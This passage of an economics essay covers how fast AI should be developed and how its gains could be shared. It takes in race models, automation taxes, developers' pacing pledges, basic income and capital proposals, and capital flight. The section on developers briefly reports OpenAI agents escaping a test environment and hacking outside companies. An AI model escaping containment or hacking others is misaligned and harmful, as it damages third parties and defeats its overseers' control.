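|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A fast, B slow | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A slow, B fast | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Both fast | 10 | 10 | 120 |

If B goes slow, A earns $60 billion by going fast and $50 billion by going slow. If B goes fast, A earns $10 billion by going fast and nothing by going slow. A therefore goes fast whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had gone slow.

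This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the real companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

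In the example, a fine of more than $10 billion for going fast would make going slow pay better whatever the other company did. The developers might also keep to a slow pace without a government if they competed repeatedly. Breaking an agreement to go slow would gain A $10 billion once, but would cost it $40 billion in every later round if B then sped up too. This works only if each can see how fast the other is going. It also fails if they expect the first very capable AI to decide the contest, since there would be no later rounds.

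Protecting workers is harder. Suppose the example had no accidents, and going fast together earned each company an extra $10 billion because it could sell more automation. Each company would then earn $60 billion when both are fast and $50 billion when both are slow. The companies would face no dilemma and have no reason to ask for a speed limit, but workers would still lose $120 billion.

### Trading caution for speed

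In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculate how much caution competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

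A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

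s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
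| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so only the direction of these differences is informative. More hostility always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then take the most risks and are less likely to win against many others.

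Surprisingly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Today's developers know a good deal about each other because they sell their models and publish test results. But they would need such information to check that everyone was keeping an agreement to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

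They suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research where skipping precautions gives a team little advantage. No particular pace follows from the model, which includes only the teams. These teams take large risks even though they would lose everything in a disaster. Real developers who expected to escape some of the harm would presumably take larger risks.

### Laying off each other's customers

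Job losses might eventually hurt the companies too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms that use AI to replace workers who are also their customers. Each firm can see that its layoffs reduce spending, but its rivals suffer most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms sell to the same public. A worker costs $100 a day and an AI system costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70 a day. After finding other work or receiving benefits, the worker is still $70 a day poorer, and would have spent half of that on the seven firms' products. The layoff therefore costs the seven firms a total of $35 a day in sales, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only a seventh of that, or $5.

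Some jobs are harder to automate than others. If the extra cost of automating a job rises steadily from $0 for the easiest to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates until that cost reaches $70 − $5 = $65, replacing 65% of its workers. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop when the extra cost reached $70 − $35 = $35, replacing 35% of their workers.

| Per original job, per day | No automation | 35% automated | 65% automated |
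|---|---|---|---|
| Change in firms' profit | 0 | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |
| Workers' income | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |

Both sides are worse off at 65% than at 35%, so the firms' owners would benefit from a rule that limited automation at every firm. A monopoly would stop at 35%. With a very large number of firms, each would ignore almost all the lost sales and automate 70% of jobs, twice the best rate for the firms as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of sales that other firms lose, which is $30 in this example. They find that a basic income would help people but wouldn't change the pace of automation, because everyone would receive it whether or not they were laid off.

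The result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that letting owners spend some doesn't eliminate the problem, but very rich owners who mostly bought from each other would have little reason to worry about workers' spending. The firms also produce the same amount however many people they lay off, so prices fall when demand falls. Lower prices benefit anyone who still buys the products, but the basic version counts only profits and wages.

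The argument therefore fits partial automation in businesses that sell to ordinary workers better than it fits a fully automated economy. As an example of firms hurrying, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. This shows how fast one company moved, but not whether layoffs reduce other firms' sales.

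### How slowly to replace workers

A slower pace can help displaced workers even if nobody loses customers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the fact that people who lose their jobs often earn less for several years and then partly recover. Suppose a clerk's pay falls from $50,000 to $30,000 while she retrains, then rises to $45,000. She could spread the loss over many years if she could borrow against the later salary, but banks rarely lend on those terms, so she has to cut her spending sharply at once.

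Firms don't account for this. A firm might value a dollar next year at 95 cents today, while the clerk is so short of money that she would take 70 cents now. Delaying automation would cost the firm little and help her a lot.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to American data on occupations since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention, but the best pace would take 22. A tax on automation would slow it to that pace, starting at about 5%, rising to 7% over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, workers whose occupations are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, or $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Other current workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The government would have to spend about $20,000 per displaced worker on wage supplements to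 help the average one as much.

The tax can end because workers eventually find new jobs. Under full automation, the clerk's pay might never recover, so she would have no future salary to borrow against. Slowing automation would give her more years of wages to save from, but there would be no obvious date to end the tax.

### Waiting to learn about the dangers

Some harm is hard to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be very harmful, and that some industries could not give up afterwards. The possible harms it lists include mass unemployment as well as cyberattacks and disinformation, so the model can cover both kinds of harm from moving fast.

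Suppose an industry produces 1 unit a year with its old technology and could produce 1.2 with AI. Output grows by 1% a year with the old technology and by 3% with AI, and people discount the future at 5%. There is a 1% chance of discovering this year that AI does harm worth one and a half times its output. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the industry can't go back to its old technology.

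An industry that got stuck would give up old output with a present value of 25. It would also suffer harm that exceeded AI's output by 0.6 a year at first, with a present value of 30. The expected loss from using AI this year is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 × 55 = 0.275 units, which is more than the 0.2 units gained, so the industry should wait.

If AI output grew by 4% instead of 3%, the expected loss would rise to 0.425 and the case for waiting would be stronger. This is because, in the model, a technology that grows faster also does harm that grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with its long future.

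As years pass without bad news, people can become more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore recommend adopting it slowly at first, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speeding up later. Private firms adopt the technology too fast if others bear part of the harm. In the example, a firm that bore only a third of the harm would adopt AI immediately.

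The model assumes that people learn about the dangers equally quickly however widely they use the technology. If they could discover a problem only through heavy use, they would learn less by waiting. But starting slowly in a few industries would still limit how many industries got stuck with the technology.

The economist Charles Jones considers the most extreme harm, human extinction. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise his 2023 model, AI raises growth but has a small chance of causing extinction, and whether to use it depends heavily on how much people who are already rich value extra wealth.

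Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year, and AI would either make everyone 100 times richer or kill everyone. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, it makes sense to accept up to a 43% risk of everyone dying. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the limit is about 14%, and even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a higher risk.

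In this calculation, everyone gains the same amount. A person whose income wouldn't rise would have no reason to accept any risk, so owners and people without property could want AI development to go at very different speeds. If the owners decide, they may accept a danger to everyone in return for wealth that mostly goes to them.

### What developers have done

Leading developers began to slow down in 2026, at least a little. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

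Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage in an incident like OpenAI's. He listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks but did not give it as a reason for the change. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies supported the call.

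In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

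The delay may have set Anthropic back much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, based on a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued meanwhile. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer can take six weeks to improve its security without falling far behind, and competition is a weaker excuse for skipping such work than Amodei's description suggests.

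Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to develop more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. The estimated effects are larger than that of the six-week delay, because the wait would apply to one model after another:

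| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the second set of estimates, also using the AI Futures Project's model. The waiting periods have modest effects because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but neither waiting period would add nearly that much time.

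No leading developer appears to have slowed down to protect jobs or incomes. The slowdowns for safety might help workers by accident, but not by much. If a 14-day wait delayed the automation of an office job by four weeks, someone earning $60,000 a year would get about $4,600 in extra wages. By comparison, Beraja and Zorzi's best policy adds six years to the time automation takes to get halfway.

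Investors have strong reasons to oppose a long slowdown. Axios calls AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market and a third of the country's wealth depend on companies tied to AI. A developer that rents $10 billion of data centres a year pays about $1.2 billion every six weeks, whether or not it trains anything. It can use the computers to serve customers during a short training delay, so the delay may cost little. A slowdown in selling automation would cost more, because those sales are supposed to pay for the data centres.

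### Rivalry between states

A government can't fine a rival country for going too fast, as it could a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In the race model, this is a case of high enmity (e). When two teams know each other's capabilities, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%, so reducing hostility between the United States and China could matter as much as any rule for companies. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety and says the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

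Lifland puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, which is longer than that lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This would slow Chinese companies only while they were behind, because one that caught up would have to do its own research.

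States also compete through economic growth, and an autocracy might invest more because it can force its people to consume less. In the Y = AK model with A = 0.5 and 10% of machines wearing out each year, a democracy that reinvests 40% of its output grows by 10% a year, while an autocracy that reinvests 60% grows by 20%. If they start at the same size, the autocracy's economy is 2.4 times as large after ten years and 5.7 times as large after twenty.

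The Soviet Union tried something similar. It grew quickly for decades, partly by investing a very large share of its output, and then slowed down, partly because more machines were of little use without more workers. Full automation would remove that limit, so the Soviet example gives less reassurance that an automated economy would slow down too.

But a democracy could copy the higher investment rate if voters or owners agreed. Consumption would drop from 60% to 40% of output, a cut of a third. Because the economy would then grow by 20% a year, average consumption would within five years be higher than on the slower path. The cut would be hard on people who had nothing to spare, unless the owners took all of it. An autocracy might also waste its advantage, as Equatorial Guinea's rulers did with its oil money. And basic welfare need not decide the contest, since a fixed welfare bill takes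 a shrinking share of a growing economy.

### What slowing down would cost

The strongest reason to hurry is that people are dying of diseases that AI might cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If mature AI could prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 20 million more deaths.

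That is about 0.25% of everyone alive. Counting only lives, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 3% and thought a year's work could remove a tenth of it should favour the delay, but someone who put the risk at 0.1% should not.

Protecting livelihoods needn't delay cures. A tax on replacing office clerks with AI wouldn't affect medical research, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes set separately for each industry work best. Slowing only the dangerous part of AI development is harder, because the same general model may help design both drugs and weapons.

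A delay also reduces output, but the loss wouldn't fall on everyone equally. If AI would otherwise raise output by 30% a year, a year's delay would leave output about 23% lower at every later date. Owners would lose a year of very high returns, but someone who is about to lose a $50,000-a-year job, owns nothing and can't count on support would gain another year's pay.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. If that is right, workers will have time to adjust even if developers race. US productivity growth was still ordinary in late 2026, which supports this view so far. But many of the delays come from fitting AI into organisations built around people, and a new company run almost entirely by AI could avoid them. Slow adoption also gives little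 protection against accidents, which can happen during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies.

One company's pause also wouldn't stop its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrates the reasoning with made-up odds. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic leads and 60% of the time when someone else does, Anthropic shouldn't stop alone.

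This reasoning is sound for a company that is the safest, but every company can believe that about itself. If five developers each think so, at least four are wrong, and all five keep racing. Amodei hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices attract staff and customers and its competitors copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing to stay in front. Competition for staff and customers is also unlikely to protect jobs, because the customers are often the employers who want to replace people.

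In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. He now thinks they could use it to study capable models and learn to align them. Extra time would also let workers retrain, as in Beraja and Zorzi's model, but under full automation there would be no jobs to retrain for. Workers would then need a government to use the time to arrange an income that didn't depend on work, preferably while they could still vote and strike.

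## Ways to spread the gains, and what competition does to them

Governments could provide an income without work in several ways. They could pay everyone cash with no conditions, which is a universal basic income (UBI). They could give everyone a stake in productive assets whose returns they could live on, which is universal basic capital (UBC). They could also hold the assets in a public fund and pay out the proceeds, or hand out computing power. The owners of machines would have to pay most of the cost, and they can move their money to countries that take less of it.

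### Cash, shares or computing power

Suppose ten people live in a fully automated economy, and one of them owns all the machines, which earn $1 million a year. A 40% tax on that income, shared equally, gives each person $40,000 a year. If the government instead divides 40% of the ownership equally, each person again receives $40,000 a year. But under the tax, one person still owns all the machines, and the other nine depend on the government continuing to collect the tax.

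Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Charity gives them none. With a UBI, they can at least vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund also lets the government vote as a shareholder and collect dividends, even from a company that has moved abroad. Universal basic capital gives those rights to citizens directly. Under the proposal that gives the most control, each citizen would own machines with a kill switch and could shut them down, much as workers go on strike. Trammell and Ho use kill switches mainly to illustrate the idea, and they warn of immense risks. For example, someone could steal a switch and use it to stop a power station.

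People could use a cash payment to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that a government should choose for them. Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons it might: some people might save too little, a large fund might get better investments than millions of small savers, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few powerful owners. The last reason seems the best. One person's hundred shares make almost no difference to who dominates a country, so people free to choose might all spend the money on something else.

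Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a slice of computing power to use, sell or donate. If the slice were a fixed number of chips, it would soon be worth little, because newer chips would do far more. A fixed fraction of all computing power would keep its value, but owning it would be much like owning shares in the data centres.

Under an AI Futures Project plan described by Growiec and colleagues, countries would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because a robot factory is harder to hide than profits are, but the machines would still belong to a few owners.

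### What still works when capital earns everything

A basic income doesn't by itself change the gap in dollars between rich and poor, since both receive the same amount. The result depends on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues follow each policy through to full automation, when nearly all income goes to physical capital such as robots and data centres:

| Policy | Gap in ownership | Gap in income |
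|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | narrower | narrower |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as UBI | unchanged | narrower |
| Robot and computing permits, paid out as UBI | unchanged | narrower |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as UBI | unchanged | somewhat narrower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as UBI | unchanged | somewhat narrower |
| Tax on AI software, paid out as UBI | unchanged | unchanged |

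The tax on software is often called a token tax, because AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. It could work well at first, while a handful of companies earn a lot from their models. But a company can copy software onto as much hardware as exists, so hardware becomes the scarce input and software's share of national income falls towards zero. If that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, a 30% tax on it would bring in 3% of national income at first and 0.03% later. Token prices also cover the cost of the chips, though, so in practice a token tax would partly tax computing power, and its revenue might fall less.

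Growiec and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who favour consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling, because a constant tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving. Such a tax raises nothing from output that people don't consume. If 90% of output went into building more machines, a tax that took half of all consumer spending would raise only 5% of output. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, that would be enough to pay everyone $60,000 a year. If AI systems used so many resources that human consumption was only 1% of that economy's output, the same tax would raise about $7,300 per person.

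Payments also have to grow with the economy, or they become a negligible share of average income. A UBI that starts at 20% of average income and never rises is worth about 0.1% of it after 20 years of 30% annual growth. Taxpayers have a reason to lobby for smaller UBI increases, whereas UBC dividends rise automatically with profits.

But UBC fails if people can sell their stakes. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate UBC stakes.

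No country has introduced a permanent UBI, but trials have generally found that people work about as much as before and feel better and more secure. Nayebi (2025) calculates in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* that profits from AI could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP once AI is 5–6 times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appear. In the United States, that would be roughly $12,600 a year per adult, which would prevent a lot of poverty but is far less than most workers earn now.

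### From voluntary promises to the Sanders bill

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* criticises both the clause and UBI for relying entirely on redistribution.

Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion today). No company earns close to that much, so the promise costs nothing now. But a company far above the threshold would give away almost a fifth of its profits every year. If it earned 20% on its capital and reinvested the rest, it would grow by about 16% a year. After 20 years, it would be only half as large as an otherwise identical rival that had made no promise.

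OpenAI once had a similar rule. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 to offer investors ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company instead.

Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing large companies and land at 2.5% of their value each year, with companies paying in shares and landowners in cash. Every American adult would receive an equal part of the shares and cash, which Altman estimated at about $13,500 a year after a decade. If people kept their shares, they would own about half of each of these companies after 27 years.

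In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill to give the public half ownership of the biggest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their stock, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Companies would pay the tax in shares, which would go into a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that only those were taxable. The bill also has rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax.

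The fund could pay out 5% of its average value a year. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that each person's first annual payment would be $1,000. A 5% payout would then be $350 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would take about $340 billion of it, leaving little for the housing, education and healthcare that the bill also mentions.

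It might be hard to raise even that much. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. If the companies did become very profitable, the payments would grow too. If payments grew 20% a year, $1,000 would become $60,000 in a little over 22 years.

Sanders also wants the fund to hold voting rights, so that the public can block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board and the Senate would confirm it. A president with a friendly Senate might therefore gain control of half the votes in every major AI company, which is a serious weakness. UBC would spread those votes among citizens, but millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together.

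Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but the general idea has wider support. President Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentioned universal capital accounts.

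Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting with expanded unemployment insurance and help for hard-hit industries. It reserves basic income, public funds and shared equity for unprecedented levels of unemployment, and expresses less confidence about what would work at that point. Waiting is risky because workers may have lost much of their bargaining power by then.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at Google DeepMind, compare a wider range of options in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They ask whether each of eleven policies gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare, can be put into practice, and holds up in different futures. Trammell and Ho rank options only by control, so they put kill switches at the top, although these would be extremely difficult to introduce.

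A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses a team of AI agents to assess 24 measures. It recommends building policy around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. Someone with no other income might receive $20,000 and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar earned, so the payments would stop once earnings reached $40,000. Payments rise automatically when wages fall, so nobody needs to predict how many jobs AI will replace. That would be a big advantage given the uncertainty about AI, which Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) argue makes policies that work in many scenarios especially valuable. After full automation, nearly everyone without property would receive the full $20,000, and the government would need to replace the revenue it now gets from taxing wages.

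### How much redistribution a larger economy needs

Tabarrok argues that AI might require little extra redistribution, because workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger economy and earn as much as they would have without AI. If they don't, the government can make up the difference:

transfer needed, as a share of GDP = (labour share without AI ÷ g) − labour share with AI

Here g is GDP with AI divided by GDP without it. If the answer is negative, workers as a group need no transfer. With a labour share of 60% without AI, the formula gives these results:

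| Labour share with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45.2% | 1.324 times | 0.1% of GDP |
| 30% | 2 times | none |
| 30% | 1.5 times | 10% of GDP |
| 0% | 2 times | 30% of GDP |
| 0% | 100 times | 0.6% of GDP |

The first row is the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published. Tabarrok's argument fails when the labour share falls faster than output grows. This matters most early on. If machines took over all work before the economy had grown much, the government would have to transfer 30% of GDP to restore workers' old incomes. Once the economy was a hundred times larger, restoring those incomes would be very cheap, but workers would then have only 0.6% of all income.

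Some workers would still lose a lot. In the extreme scenario, restoring cognitive workers' lost pay would take about 9% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues say compensation on this scale for a new technology has no precedent. Tabarrok replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slaveowners about 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. These are weak precedents, because the surge in unemployment benefits was brief and the slaveowners were politically influential people who were paid only once. Social Security and Medicare are better evidence that a government can raise the money. They cost more than 8% of American GDP every year, but their recipients vote in large numbers.

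Tabarrok would also help workers by taxing wages less and consumption more. If workers do 45% of consumption, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them a dollar and costs them 45 cents, for a gain of 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would therefore give them 2.75% of GDP without raising total revenue. The gain would be smaller if owners saved more of their income than workers did. Workers might then do 60% of the consumption with 45% of the income, and would gain only 40 cents per dollar.

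Abolishing the tax on wages would help little under full automation. If wages were 2% of GDP and the government taxed them at 30%, workers would save at most 0.6% of GDP, and people with no wages would save nothing.

### Why capital would become harder to tax

Most governments tax income from capital less than income from work, and Trammell thinks this is mainly because capital can move more easily. People care where they live, but few care where their investments are. He expects full automation to make capital even more mobile.

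Owners can shift capital abroad by building their next factories there, without moving existing ones. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and one of them raises its taxes. Investors respond by reinvesting all their returns from both countries in the lower-tax country. Once total capital has grown by half, that country has twice as much as the other. This takes just over eight years at a return of 5% a year and about seven months at 100%.

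The shift is faster if machines wear out or become obsolete, because investors also stop replacing them in the high-tax country. If returns are what remains after the cost of replacement, the number of years needed is:

| Return | No machines wear out | 10% wear out each year | 30% wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

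AI hardware may already lose value at around 30% a year. Data centres could therefore move quickly even with ordinary returns.

A shortage of skilled workers now limits where companies can build. Robot factories wouldn't need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere with energy and raw materials. Trammell adds that new technology may let owners put a lot of capital in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it.

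Other countries can put pressure on a tax haven today because its real economy is usually small and has much more to lose from sanctions than theirs do. With full automation, a haven could become too large to threaten. If it started with 1% of the world's capital and attracted all new investment, it would have more capital than the rest of the world combined after about 14 years at a 5% return, or after less than three years at 30%.

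This is an extreme case, because investors would worry about putting everything in one place, and the haven might run out of land or power. Governments could also restrict exports of robots and chips. But a country could face pressure to cut taxes even if it would lose only some of its investment. If an owner earned 20% a year before tax and reinvested everything, a 25% tax on returns would cut the owner's growth to 15%. After 20 years, a competitor who started with the same wealth in an untaxed country would be 2.3 times as rich.

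A country could protect its revenue from companies moving abroad by taxing sales instead of factories. Growiec and colleagues cite a UBC proposal by M. B. Garman that bases each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A company that moved its robots to a tax haven would still owe a contribution on those sales. This should work well while ordinary people still have money to spend. It would work less well after full automation, because most sales might be between machine owners, who could arrange them in other countries, and the country's own people would have little to spend unless they already received some of the profits.

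### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell concludes that after full automation, a worldwide tax on capital or its income, with higher rates for richer people, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Under such a tax, the country that hosted the most machines would have no tax advantage over the others. He also wants to redistribute capital itself, not just its income, so that a few owners don't end up with the power.

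Such a tax would slow growth more than it does now. Today, saving less makes an economy somewhat poorer but doesn't permanently slow its growth. In the Y = AK model, growth depends directly on reinvestment. In the earlier example, reinvesting 40% of output produced 10% growth. If the tax led owners to reinvest only 36%, growth would fall to 8%. After 50 years the economy would be 47 times its original size instead of 117 times. That is a large loss, but someone who owned nothing would still be much better off with a tenth of the average income in the smaller economy than with no income in the larger one.

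Trammell points out that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this cost in such an economy. It would also let ownership keep concentrating until a few people had all the capital. That may be acceptable to Tom Holden, who thinks inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth, but it isn't to anyone who worries about what the owners could do with their power. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders wouldn't solve this either, because the rich might put off most of their spending until a government taxed them less.

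Taxing large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving than taxing living owners would. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend. Trammell would use some of the revenue to add to small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

A tax on land would avoid both problems, since nobody can move land abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. Trammell doubts it would be enough to limit inequality. It can be hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, and natural resources earn no more than 5% of income. If the tax on a piece of land exceeded its rent, nobody would want to own it.

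But a land tax might be enough to support people. A tax that took all of that 5% would raise only about $730 per person today, but about $73,000 in an economy a hundred times larger. A government that mainly wanted to guarantee good living standards could therefore rely heavily on this tax. It would need a tax on capital only if it also wanted to limit the owners' wealth and power.

A worldwide tax would also need an authority that could find and tax machines everywhere, including at sea and in space. That authority would come close to the single world power that Bostrom calls a singleton, with the same risk of permanent oppression. Trammell has a "tenuous hope" that AI could help countries monitor each other and keep their promises without such an authority.

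### A stake now or a payment every year

Giving people shares before full automation would insure them against AI taking their jobs, because the shares would pay more just as wages fell. If AI disappointed, the shares would be worth little, but people would still have their wages. Buying early can also be much cheaper. At the valuations that Quiroz-Gutierrez and Inquisitr report, a 5% stake in Anthropic would have cost about $3 billion in March 2025 and about $75 billion at its public offering in November 2026.

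A payment that politicians vote on each year is easier to take back than shares that citizens own individually. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. A government would have to confiscate property from every citizen to take back individually owned shares, which would be harder to present as a budget decision.

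Trammell and Ho think the fear that a UBI would eventually disappear may be too fatalistic, because rich countries have long supported old and disabled people. They compare sustaining a UBI to the way taxpayers enforce taxes on each other. Each rich person pays partly because the others fund a legal system that punishes tax evaders. But a shock could end that cooperation, and people who had only a UBI would have nothing to fall back on.

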